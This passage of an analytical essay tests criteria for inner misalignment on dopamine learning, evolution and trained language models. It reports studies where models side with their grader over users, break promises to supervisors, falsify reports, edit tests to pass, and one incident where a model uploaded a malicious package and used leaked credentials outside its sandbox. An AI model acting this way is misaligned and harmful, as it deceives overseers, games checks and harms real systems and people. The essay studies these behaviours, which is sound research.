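This also complicates Turner's statement that the circuit's objective is to maximise its own activation. If V never changed, δ would be the reward plus a potential-based bonus of the kind Ng and colleagues studied, so the best policies for δ and r would be the same. But V changes as the animal learns, and as its predictions improve, its prediction errors average out to zero whether it is earning a lot of reward or a little. So r, the reward that enters the calculation, is a better candidate for y than the release of dopamine.

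Even the standard account of dopamine is now in doubt. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm that will either greatly improve the theory or abandon it. Many dopamine neurons do not show the expected pattern. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before those cues were linked to reward.

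Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, trained thirsty mice with a tone followed by sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but over hundreds of trials they collected it faster. The data fitted a model in which dopamine controls how much the mouse changes its behaviour after each trial, not whether the change is for better or worse. If that is right, dopamine is not the score being improved. In this narrow task, though, training steadily improved something an observer can name, the speed at which the mice collected the water.

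*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice given a tone and sugar water about once a minute needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection. Mice given one pairing every ten minutes needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard prediction-error models did not reproduce this pattern. A model in which each reward prompts learning about the events before it did reproduce it. Both groups ended up licking at similar rates in response to the tone, so the finding challenges accounts of how mice learn more than accounts of what they eventually learn in this task.

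*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct difficulty for a single objective. Mice learned to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it instead reflected how unexpected the mouse's own action was, given the sound. This signal did not respond to the size of the reward, and it shrank as the action became predictable. Stimulating dopamine release there made the mice more likely to repeat the action they had just taken in response to that sound.

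Turner's several dimensions of feedback do not cover the signal in the tail of the striatum well. Sweetness and warmth are things an animal could get more of, but this signal strengthens the repetition of an action whether or not the action is rewarded. A mouse that tried to maximise it would have to keep taking actions it did not expect to take, which would work against the habits the signal helps to form. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the signal cannot support learning from reward by itself, but it helps to stabilise what the animal has learned through the reward signal.

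### Where the first condition holds

The answer depends on which y the speaker chooses. If y is the total reward from the steering system over a lifetime, the first condition is unsupported. Nobody can write down that total, no known theorem covers the brain's learning, and in the closest experiments people and pigeons settle for less than they could earn. An endless human life might still maximise reward, but the person who claims misalignment has to show that it would. Refusal to wirehead doesn't show this, because it bears only on the second condition.

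The first condition is much more plausible for narrower targets. An animal that repeatedly chooses between options with stable rewards and no delayed harms will often come to favour the better one, although undermatching means it may not choose that option every time. A brain's predictions of reward are also likely to become accurate in situations it meets often, even if the prediction-error account of dopamine needs revision. In these cases, a researcher can name y, measure it and observe where training leads.

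The second condition is harder to test in a brain than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues could stop training, move the coin and watch a fixed policy fail, but a brain continues learning during the test. If a mouse keeps licking at a tone after the water stops, it may have learned to pursue the tone as a proxy, or it may not have updated its predictions yet. To show inner misalignment, a researcher has to find behaviour that appears before the mouse has had time to learn from the change, and show that a rival goal explains it better than habit does.

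## Can humans be misaligned with evolutionary fitness?

The other half of Pope's premise is that human values are an inner alignment failure with respect to evolution. People cite this example more often than any other. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, criticises the lesson they usually draw from it, which is that engineers who optimise an AI for some X shouldn't expect it to pursue X, since evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness and humans don't pursue that. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps other carriers of its genes to have.

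### Persons, genes and species

Natural selection changes how common each gene is from one generation to the next. It does not train an individual person, whose genome stays the same for life. The closest counterpart to a network's parameters is therefore the population's gene pool, and a single life is more like one test run of a policy that those genes helped build.

If x is the human species and y is the number of copies of its genes, there is no failure to explain. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success in roughly this way and concludes that humans are enormously successful. But selection changes a gene's share of the population's genes, not the total number of copies. If a population grows tenfold and every gene keeps its share, there are ten times as many copies of each gene, although selection has favoured none of them. Low birth rates alone don't show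 a failure to maximise a gene's share either, because no share would change if every couple had half as many children.

Gwern avoided this difficulty by comparing people with what they could have done. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children with little effort, so most men could increase their fitness more than a hundredfold, and they know it, but almost none try. Sotala answered that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so it is unsurprising that evolution did not select for using them. Both points can be true, because Gwern's is about how far people now fall short of y, while Sotala's is about what the training conditions contained.

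### Fisher's theorem and a population of cooperators

The first condition also requires that selection maximise y in the limit. R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" seems to prove that it does. According to the theorem, a population's mean fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation that genes cause when their separate effects are added up. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness could apparently never fall.

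Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains why this reading fails. Each version of a gene, or allele, has an average effect β, roughly the change in fitness from giving a random individual one more copy. If Pᵢ is the frequency of allele i, mean fitness is

W̄ = 2 Σ Pᵢβᵢ.

Both the frequencies and the average effects can change between generations. On the interpretation that George Price proposed in 1972, Fisher's theorem covers only the change in frequencies and keeps the effects at their old values:

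2 Σ (P′ᵢ − Pᵢ) βᵢ = σ²_A / W̄,

where σ²_A is the additive variance. This equation is correct, but it leaves out the part of the change that comes from new values of β.

That part can be the larger one. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs and have offspring of their own type. A cooperator has 3 offspring after meeting a cooperator and 0 after meeting a defector. A defector has 5 after meeting a cooperator and 1 after meeting a defector. If a share p of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average fitness is 3p and a defector's is 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The population's mean fitness is 1 + 3p − p².

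| Share of cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 (for a first defector) | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 0 (for a first cooperator) | 1 | 1 |

Defectors always have higher fitness than cooperators, by 1 + p, so once a mutation produces a defector, selection moves the population towards universal defection. Mean fitness falls from 3 to 1 in the process.

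Fisher's theorem holds throughout. These organisms breed true, so a type's average effect is its fitness, and the factor of 2 disappears. Starting from 90% cooperators, one generation of selection reduces their share to 84.1%. At the old fitness values, this shift towards the fitter type would have raised mean fitness by 0.112, which is the variance in fitness (0.3249) divided by the initial mean (2.89). But both types now meet fewer cooperators, which lowers the mean by 0.187, so it falls by 0.075 overall.

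Birch rejects the claim that selection pushes mean fitness up while the environment pushes it down, because selection itself caused the downward push by making cooperators rarer. If the mix of types counts as part of the "environment", one can say that selection raises mean fitness in a constant environment, but selection cannot act here without changing that mix. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accordingly speak of at most a "tendency" towards higher mean fitness, which need not be realised.

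The first condition is false in this example if y is the population's mean fitness, but true if y is each organism's own fitness given what the others do, because a lone cooperator among defectors would get 0 instead of 1. Okasha and Paternotte use games like this to show that the two kinds of maximisation are independent.

Selection does not always settle into a stable state. Sotala describes bacteria that make a toxin together with its antidote. They kill their rivals and take over. Once the rivals are gone, the toxin is a waste of energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote spread, followed by bacteria that make neither. These have no defence, and the toxin makers can invade again. A claim about what selection maximises "in the limit" doesn't refer to anything here unless the speaker means an average over the cycle.

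### Genes that interact

Mean fitness can fall even if organisms don't affect one another. In the simplest models, selection raises mean fitness until it reaches a maximum. These models assume that only one gene matters, mating is random, and genotypes differ only in survival and have fixed fitness. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran studied a standard model with two genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) summarises the results as showing that mean fitness may decrease from one generation to the next, and that the population generally comes to rest at points that are not stationary values of mean fitness. Birch explains that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so an allele that helped a parent in one combination may harm the offspring in another, while selection responds only to how well the allele's present carriers do.

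### Grafen's case for inclusive fitness

Biologists who study behaviour usually use a different sense of maximisation, in which an organism acts as if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. They often predict behaviour well by asking what such an organism would do. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) gave what he described as the first fully explicit argument broadly supporting their assumption that selection tends to produce such organisms.

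Grafen connects the Price equation, which describes how selection changes gene frequencies, to an optimisation programme, a tool borrowed from economics. The programme specifies a set of possible phenotypes (traits or behaviours) and a quantity to maximise over them. He proves that every organism has the best phenotype in the set if and only if there are no fitness differences for selection to act on and no phenotype absent from the population that selection would favour. The proofs assume no mutation, fair inheritance between alleles, and fitness that does not depend on how common each type is.

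The last assumption excludes the case of the cooperators and defectors. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar doubts that anything closely related to fitness is maximised in such cases. Biologists have suggested treating the current mix of types as part of the environment, but then the best strategy may change from one generation to the next.

Birch also objects that, even when all the assumptions hold, the state that Grafen's links describe is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Suppose that the best phenotype requires one copy each of alleles A and B, and that every organism has both. There are no fitness differences and no better phenotype to introduce, so everyone is optimal, as Grafen's links imply. With random mating, however, only half of the next generation will have both alleles, while a quarter will be AA and a quarter BB, so the population immediately leaves the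 optimum. Conversely, a population can remain stable even though many people lack the best phenotype, as with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which protects people with one copy against malaria.

Grafen has discussed such cases and calls them exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte reply that the links would be just as true in a world where genetic obstacles were everywhere, so the links can't show that such obstacles are rare. The success of behavioural biology may show this, but that is evidence from observation. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen stresses that fitness maximisation in his sense does not involve Lyapunov or gradient functions, which mathematicians use to show that a process moves steadily towards some point. The first condition is a claim about where a process leads, so his theorem would not establish it even if nobody disputed the assumptions.

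Birch suggests identifying the special circumstances in which selection does maximise fitness, then checking whether they held for a particular trait. Some traits do come close to the best available, which needs explaining. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops where genetic obstacles hold it up. Given enough time, new mutations remove the obstacles, and the streetcar reaches a last stop where every organism does the best it can given what the others do. This requires the selective environment to stay the same throughout. Someone with evidence that such circumstances held for a trait can assert the first condition for that trait, much as successful training runs support it for CoinRun.

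### Sotala's objection and the replies

Sotala objects to naming fitness as the target at all. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a pale colour, using all of the palest ones, 75% of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the "light" allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the "dark" allele goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These fitness values measure how strongly he favours pale moths, but he is selecting for paleness. Any trait a breeder selected for would have the higher fitness by definition.

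He thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. Pale peppered moths had the advantage in England until soot darkened the cities. Dark moths then had it until the air improved, when pale ones regained it. In his view, selection favored a series of traits, never a single objective called fitness. Humans were selected to want sex, children and many other things, and to care for their children, and they still do.

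One commenter accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion, because cause and effect are ordered differently in breeding and natural selection. A breeder chooses a colour and then arranges which moths reproduce. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. The commenter therefore thought survival and reproduction describe the target better than a list of colours that changes with the soot.

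Another reply to Sotala used the example of fur length. Selection favours long fur while animals live in a cold place and short fur once they live in a warm one, but throughout it also favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur", which some animals actually follow. In principle, fitness could be written as one enormous rule of this kind. Selection always favours everything that coincides with fitness in the current conditions, as with doors and red things in the mazes. According to the reply, what animals want differs from what selection favours because complex goals are harder to represent and calculate. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent fitness, and for most of human evolution a person who calculated it would probably have made too many mistakes.

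Sotala also denies that contraception marks a break with the past, because foragers limited their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 study, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. Gwern replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother still bears the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. Another commenter pointed out that foragers, unlike people in many rich countries today, had enough children to replace themselves. One commenter doubted that the Ayoreo figure was typical but had no better figure.

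### Birth control and masturbation

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth classifies birth control and masturbation, which people often cite together, as different kinds of failure. Wanting birth control pills did not reduce our ancestors' fitness, because the pills did not exist. Even humans perfectly optimised for the ancestral environment could therefore want them, so he calls this an outer failure. He calls masturbation an inner failure because it was always possible and, he presumes, wasteful, so a better-optimised human would not have done it. His model case of an inner failure is a gene that biases fertilisation in its own favour and spreads even though it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

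A commenter who said they had no medical training questioned whether masturbation reduces fitness. They argued that sperm cells have a limited lifespan, so when sex is not an option there may be nothing to waste, and clearing out old cells might even benefit later children. They also mentioned research linking frequent ejaculation with less prostate cancer, but did not know whether anyone had replicated it or whether the link was causal. If masturbation did not reduce fitness, Wentworth's example would not show an inner failure, but nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of its effect on fitness.

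By Collman's criterion, the pill is a better example than masturbation. The second condition requires a change in circumstances, which the pill involves, whereas masturbation would already have fallen short under the old circumstances.

### Fitness in a named environment

The example is easiest to defend if the speaker drops the claim that selection maximises fitness everywhere. Let C be the life of human foragers before modern contraception, x the inherited desires common among them, and y the number of surviving descendants those desires produced relative to rival inherited desires. Let C′ be a modern city with pharmacies. The first condition then requires only that selection under C, had it continued, would have favoured desires that did at least as well as any available rival. Frequency dependence is not a problem as long as "rival" means an alternative assessed given what everyone else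 is doing.

The restriction has to apply to the first condition, not to y itself. If y were "descendants left while living as a forager", nothing anyone does in a city could reduce it, so the second condition could never be met.

The commenter who disputed Sotala's moths makes the second half of the case, which is that the ancestral environment selected for drives that reliably led to descendants there, but the same drives lead to far fewer in modern surroundings. The proxy is the whole mixture of drives Sotala describes, including the desire for children, which competes with the others. The argument therefore doesn't require that people acquired a new desire or that sex was ever their only motive. Gwern's sperm donors are the evidence of a shortfall in descendants.

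It remains uncertain whether human desires were near a best response under C. The environment may not have been stable for long enough, and different foragers lived in very different places. Biologists would have to show this for each desire separately, as Birch recommends. The failure may also be temporary. Gwern expects that if sperm banks lasted for enough millennia, men would gradually evolve an innate craving to use them.

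### What follows for trained systems

In the comments, Sotala came to distinguish two conclusions. He accepts the weaker one, that a behaviour, once created, continues even when it no longer serves the purpose that explains it, so training an AI to do X in one context gives no particular reason to expect X in a very different one. He rejects the stronger one, that the human case gives reason to expect an AI's behaviour to diverge from X beyond recognition. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes a similar distinction. It treats the claim that people trade fitness off against other values as hopefully uncontroversial, and the claim that an AI which valued goodness only as much as we value fitness would produce a poor future as open to argument.

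The commenter thought the weaker conclusion was enough to cause concern. Some drives, such as breathing, almost dictate the behaviour, but curiosity or the fear of death leaves people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could wipe out a disease, and then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people eradicated smallpox with the same motives they had always had. An AI with equally abstract drives might likewise act in ways it never did in training. Sotala answered that our ancestors would have understood why anyone wanted to end smallpox, and that people would generally be happy with an AI whose values carried over that well.

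They also disagree about how much better engineers can do than evolution. Sotala expects an AI to keep its objective more reliably than humans did, because engineers can train it on one constant goal from the start, while evolution gave us many competing ones. The reply about fur counters that training on human values would also select for everything that coincides with them on the training data, and that the result would probably be whatever matches that data most simply.

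## Can the criteria be applied to language models?

Sotala expects engineers to train an AI on one constant goal from the start, but developers of language models usually change the goal at least twice. They first train the model to predict text, then to write answers that people prefer, and then to solve tasks that a grader, often a program, can score. Anyone who calls the finished model inner misaligned has to say which stage supplied y, because a model can do exactly what one stage rewarded and still fail to meet the standard of another.

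### Predicting the next token

In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Let p(t) be the share of cases in which token t follows a given context in the source of the text, and let q(t) be the model's probability for t. The expected loss in that context is

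−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t) + Σ p(t) ln [p(t)/q(t)].

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second is never negative, because ln u ≥ 1 − 1/u for every positive u, and therefore

Σ p(t) ln [p(t)/q(t)] ≥ Σ [p(t) − q(t)] = 1 − 1 = 0.

It is zero only if q(t) = p(t) for every token, so the best possible model gives each token its true probability of coming next in the source.

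Suppose 80% of texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% wrongly continue with "Sydney".

| Model's probability for "Canberra" | Model's probability for "Sydney" | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

A language model is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true, so a model that repeats a common mistake as often as people make it has learned its objective perfectly. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer has a higher loss.

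The first condition is easier to meet in pretraining than in much of reinforcement learning. The text supplies the next token whatever the model predicted, so the model can't miss the answer through poor exploration, as the greedy agent that always went left did. But as with other deep networks, evidence that training approaches the optimum has to come from actual runs.

The speaker must also say what "in the limit" means for the data. If developers keep drawing fresh text from the same source, the optimum is p. If they repeat one fixed collection forever, most long contexts occur only once, so a model minimises loss by memorising the token that followed each of them.

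For text that nobody would have written, there is often no target. The probability of a token after a context c is the probability of c followed by that token, divided by the probability of c. If c never occurs in the source, this is zero divided by zero. The overall loss also weights each context by how often it occurs, so the model's prediction after c has no effect on the loss. For example, a user might paste in a news report dated 2150 and ask the model to continue it. We can call the continuation strange or harmful, but we can't say that it departs from the true distribution unless we extend that distribution to cover the report, for instance in one of the ways proposed in *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*.

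Even on ordinary text, a model may behave badly because it is predicting well. A model that continues a story with a dishonest narrator should write lies, since the narrator would. The apparent goals in its output belong to the character, and a reader who takes them for the model's own has changed y from prediction to honesty. Showing a departure from prediction would require comparing the model's probabilities with what people write in such stories.

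Ngo restricts *Outer vs inner misalignment* to reinforcement learning because the distinction is clearest there. He thinks the same concepts could apply elsewhere if "model" replaced "policy" and "loss function" replaced "reward function", but he calls it an important open question how far the inner alignment problem will appear outside reinforcement learning. His definition of goals requires a model to estimate internally how valuable different outcomes are, and he says we don't know whether GPT-3, a model from 2020, does this for the outcomes of a conversation.

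### A prompt as the training conditions

Shah and colleagues found a failure in a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each one, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for the unknown values and then gives the answer.

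Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it produced needless questions when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had typed 6. The prompt had instructed it to give the value once it had the values of all the variables.

Here the ten dialogues serve as training, although no parameter of the network changes. C consists of the pretrained Gopher and the prompt, and the learning rule is whatever the network does with the text it is given. Training "without end" would mean adding more and more examples with two unknowns, but the prompt can't exceed some maximum length. The limit of endless training is therefore an idealisation, and the speaker would have to rely on how the model behaves as the prompt grows.

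Shah and colleagues take the intended goal to be computing the expression with as few questions as possible, and the proxy to be asking at least one question before answering. The two agree on all ten examples. The written instruction gives an independent reason to choose the intended goal as y, and Gopher's correct arithmetic shows that the model had not simply broken down. With this choice of y, the example fits the second condition well.

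The verdict may change if y is prediction. In all ten dialogues, the computer asks a question before answering, so someone guessing how the document continues might well expect another question, even a silly one. Perhaps Gopher predicted badly, or perhaps it predicted well and the prompt specified the task poorly. Nobody can check this against the true distribution, because people do not write enough documents of this kind to show what usually follows.

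### The optimum of preference training

In the next stage, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, on people's choices between answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score highly with the reward model. Shang and colleagues distinguish this score from the "ground truth" reward that supposedly lies behind people's choices, and either could serve as y.

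It can be hard to find out what people would have rewarded. InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had trained mostly on innocent questions and had learned to be informative even when that did harm. But its developers had told the people comparing answers during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so those people might have preferred the harmful answer. One of the developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues therefore left open whether this was goal misgeneralisation.

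Developers may also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the starting model gives answer a to some prompt, π(a) the trained model's probability, and R(a) the reward. Training then aims to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(a) R(a) − β Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π₀(a)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define a new distribution:

π_β(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β).

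Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(a) = β ln [π_β(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z.

If we put this into J(π), the terms containing π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π_β(a)].

The remaining sum has the same form as the one in pretraining, so it is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β. The best policy is therefore π_β, the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(R/β) and then normalised.

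Suppose the starting model gives a worse answer with probability 0.9 and a better one with probability 0.1, and that their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the better answer ends up with probability

0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) ≈ 0.23.

| β | Probability of the better answer at the optimum | J at the optimum | J if the model always gave the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.159 | −1.303 |
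| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.247 | −0.151 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.7698 | 0.7697 |

With β = 1, training that finds the exact optimum produces a model that gives the worse answer 77% of the time. If y is reward alone, the first condition is false, and more training would not make it true. If y is reward minus the penalty, the first condition can hold, because giving the worse answer that often maximises y. With β = 0.1, the two choices of y hardly differ in this example, but they would differ more if the better answer had started out much rarer.

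If such a model repeats a bad habit from pretraining, a critic therefore can't conclude that it learned a proxy for reward, because the penalty may have made the habit worth keeping. To tell, the critic needs to know β, the starting model and the rewards, and has to compare the model's answers with π_β instead of with the best answer.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

In the third stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, and a grader scores the results, often by running tests. If every attempt fails, as in the zero-reward experiments, the model may learn nothing. Shang and colleagues point out that even these scores are usually imperfect proxies, because tests cover only some of what a program should do and checks on mathematics usually ignore intermediate steps.

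A model could learn to do the task as its developers intended, or learn to work out what the grader checks and satisfy those checks. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. An agent that collects a lot of reward without representing a grader does not count.

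The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3 model decided to satisfy the grader. However, models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests. One model chose the user's preference, reasoning that the test's graders would reward this.

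Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

Their first version, which changed only one party's preference, failed. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that an invented European law required it. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law. A model that reads about the grader's tastes could likewise infer that users share them, and follow them for the users' sake.

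To prevent this, the researchers set two parties against each other and trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

(share of programs with comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second copy).

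A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model that serves users should have a negative gap, and one that ignores both should have a gap of about zero. Neither style is more correct, so a model that only wants to write good code has no reason to change its style with the documents. The researchers used three such style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. When they averaged results, they compared log odds instead of shares, because a share already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

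Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to favour a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users. Still, the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

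### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The rise in the grader's gap was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

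Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model needed administrator rights, and to get them it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, which it also needed to finish the task. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while the leadership demanded honesty, and in others the two preferences were swapped.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
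|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading those in which the grader rewards finishing, so these documents did not teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The checkpoints differed similarly in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

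A further test used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5. These figures cover one choice of style and one set of short tasks. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests, though to very different degrees.

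All the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The fine-tuning might change more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably. If they used it on a new model and found no reward-seeking, they would not know whether there was none or whether the documents had failed to instill the intended beliefs.

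### Is following the grader pursuit of y or a departure from it?

If y is the score the grader gives, a model that follows the grader is pursuing y. The first condition is then plausible, since reinforcement learning raises this score. On this reading, the late o3 checkpoint looks like a success for inner alignment, and any fault is a failure of outer alignment, because it lies in what the grader rewards.

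If y is what the developers want, the same behaviour departs from y, and the grader's approval is the proxy. Højmark and colleagues describe the behaviour this way. But anyone who claims this must show that training would have led to what the developers want. The intended goal and the proxy earned the same score when the grader judged correctly, as doors and red things did in the mazes, but training favoured the proxy whenever the grader was wrong. The claim of inner misalignment therefore depends on how accurate the graders were during training, which measuring the finished model can't establish.

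One could also take y to be the rule that the real grader applied. The documents about coding style were false, so a model that switches to single quotes to please the grader may gain nothing under that rule. It is pursuing what it believes the grader rewards. If it falls short of y, the cause may be a false belief rather than the rival goal that the second condition requires.

The measure also does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake. The model might seek approval only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both cases as reward-seeking, but in the second case the proxy in Collman's sense would be the unknown goal, not approval. The results are still evidence against a confident version of Turner's 2022 prediction that training would not produce agents that mainly value reward, because on these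 tasks the model's beliefs about the grader often outweighed what users or developers wanted.

### What successive stages leave behind

A model that has been through all three stages may predict ordinary text less accurately than it did after the first. This would not count as inner misalignment, because the developers deliberately replaced the objective. But the effects of earlier training can persist. The penalty in preference training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Brown and Young's maze agents often kept preferences from their first stage after a second stage. A claim of inner misalignment must therefore specify which stage would continue "without end" and what the model was like when that stage began.

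Other recent work suggests that models learn about their graders even when they don't write about them. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such hidden reasoning grew over training, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward. The drop in reward is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the representation helped the model score well.

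Anthropic examined the effects of training tasks in an assessment published in September 2026, after several of its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. One suspected cause was "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence or rules that stand in the way of its task. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through the training of Claude Mythos 5 and continued training it with more tasks meant to teach limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the midway checkpoint. It fell to 2.8 with the extra tasks, and to 4.1 in the released version of Mythos 5. C therefore includes which tasks developers leave out of training, as well as which they use.

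Training may also have made it easier for models to excuse harm. Many training tasks take place on imitation websites. When a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or entered false information, and reasoned that this was acceptable because nothing was real. This was true in training, so "avoid harming real people" and "ignore harm, because this is a simulation" could lead to the same outcomes for actual people. The outcomes differ when the model reaches the real internet. However, the behavior occurred in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so the scores do not seem to have strengthened it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

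It did find that rewarding cheating had an effect. In a simplified simulation of an attack that another company's agents had carried out on the platform Hugging Face, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained on tasks that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs. Like the experiment with Redwood's models, this one compares a model with a deliberately altered version of itself, so it gives firmer evidence about the effects of training than comparing models that differ in many ways.

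### One incident under the two conditions

The most serious incident in Anthropic's assessment occurred during an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a real company's database. Throughout, it mostly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

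If Mythos 5 believed the systems were not real, the incident might be a factual mistake and not evidence of a rival goal. Anthropic leaned towards that view in July 2026 but later changed its mind, partly because of two experiments. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only 1% of its actions.

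The researchers also went back to the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of continuations with or without the added signs, so its stated doubts had little influence on what it did.

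But the proxy can't be "finish the exercise whatever the harm". When the researchers added a line explicitly saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

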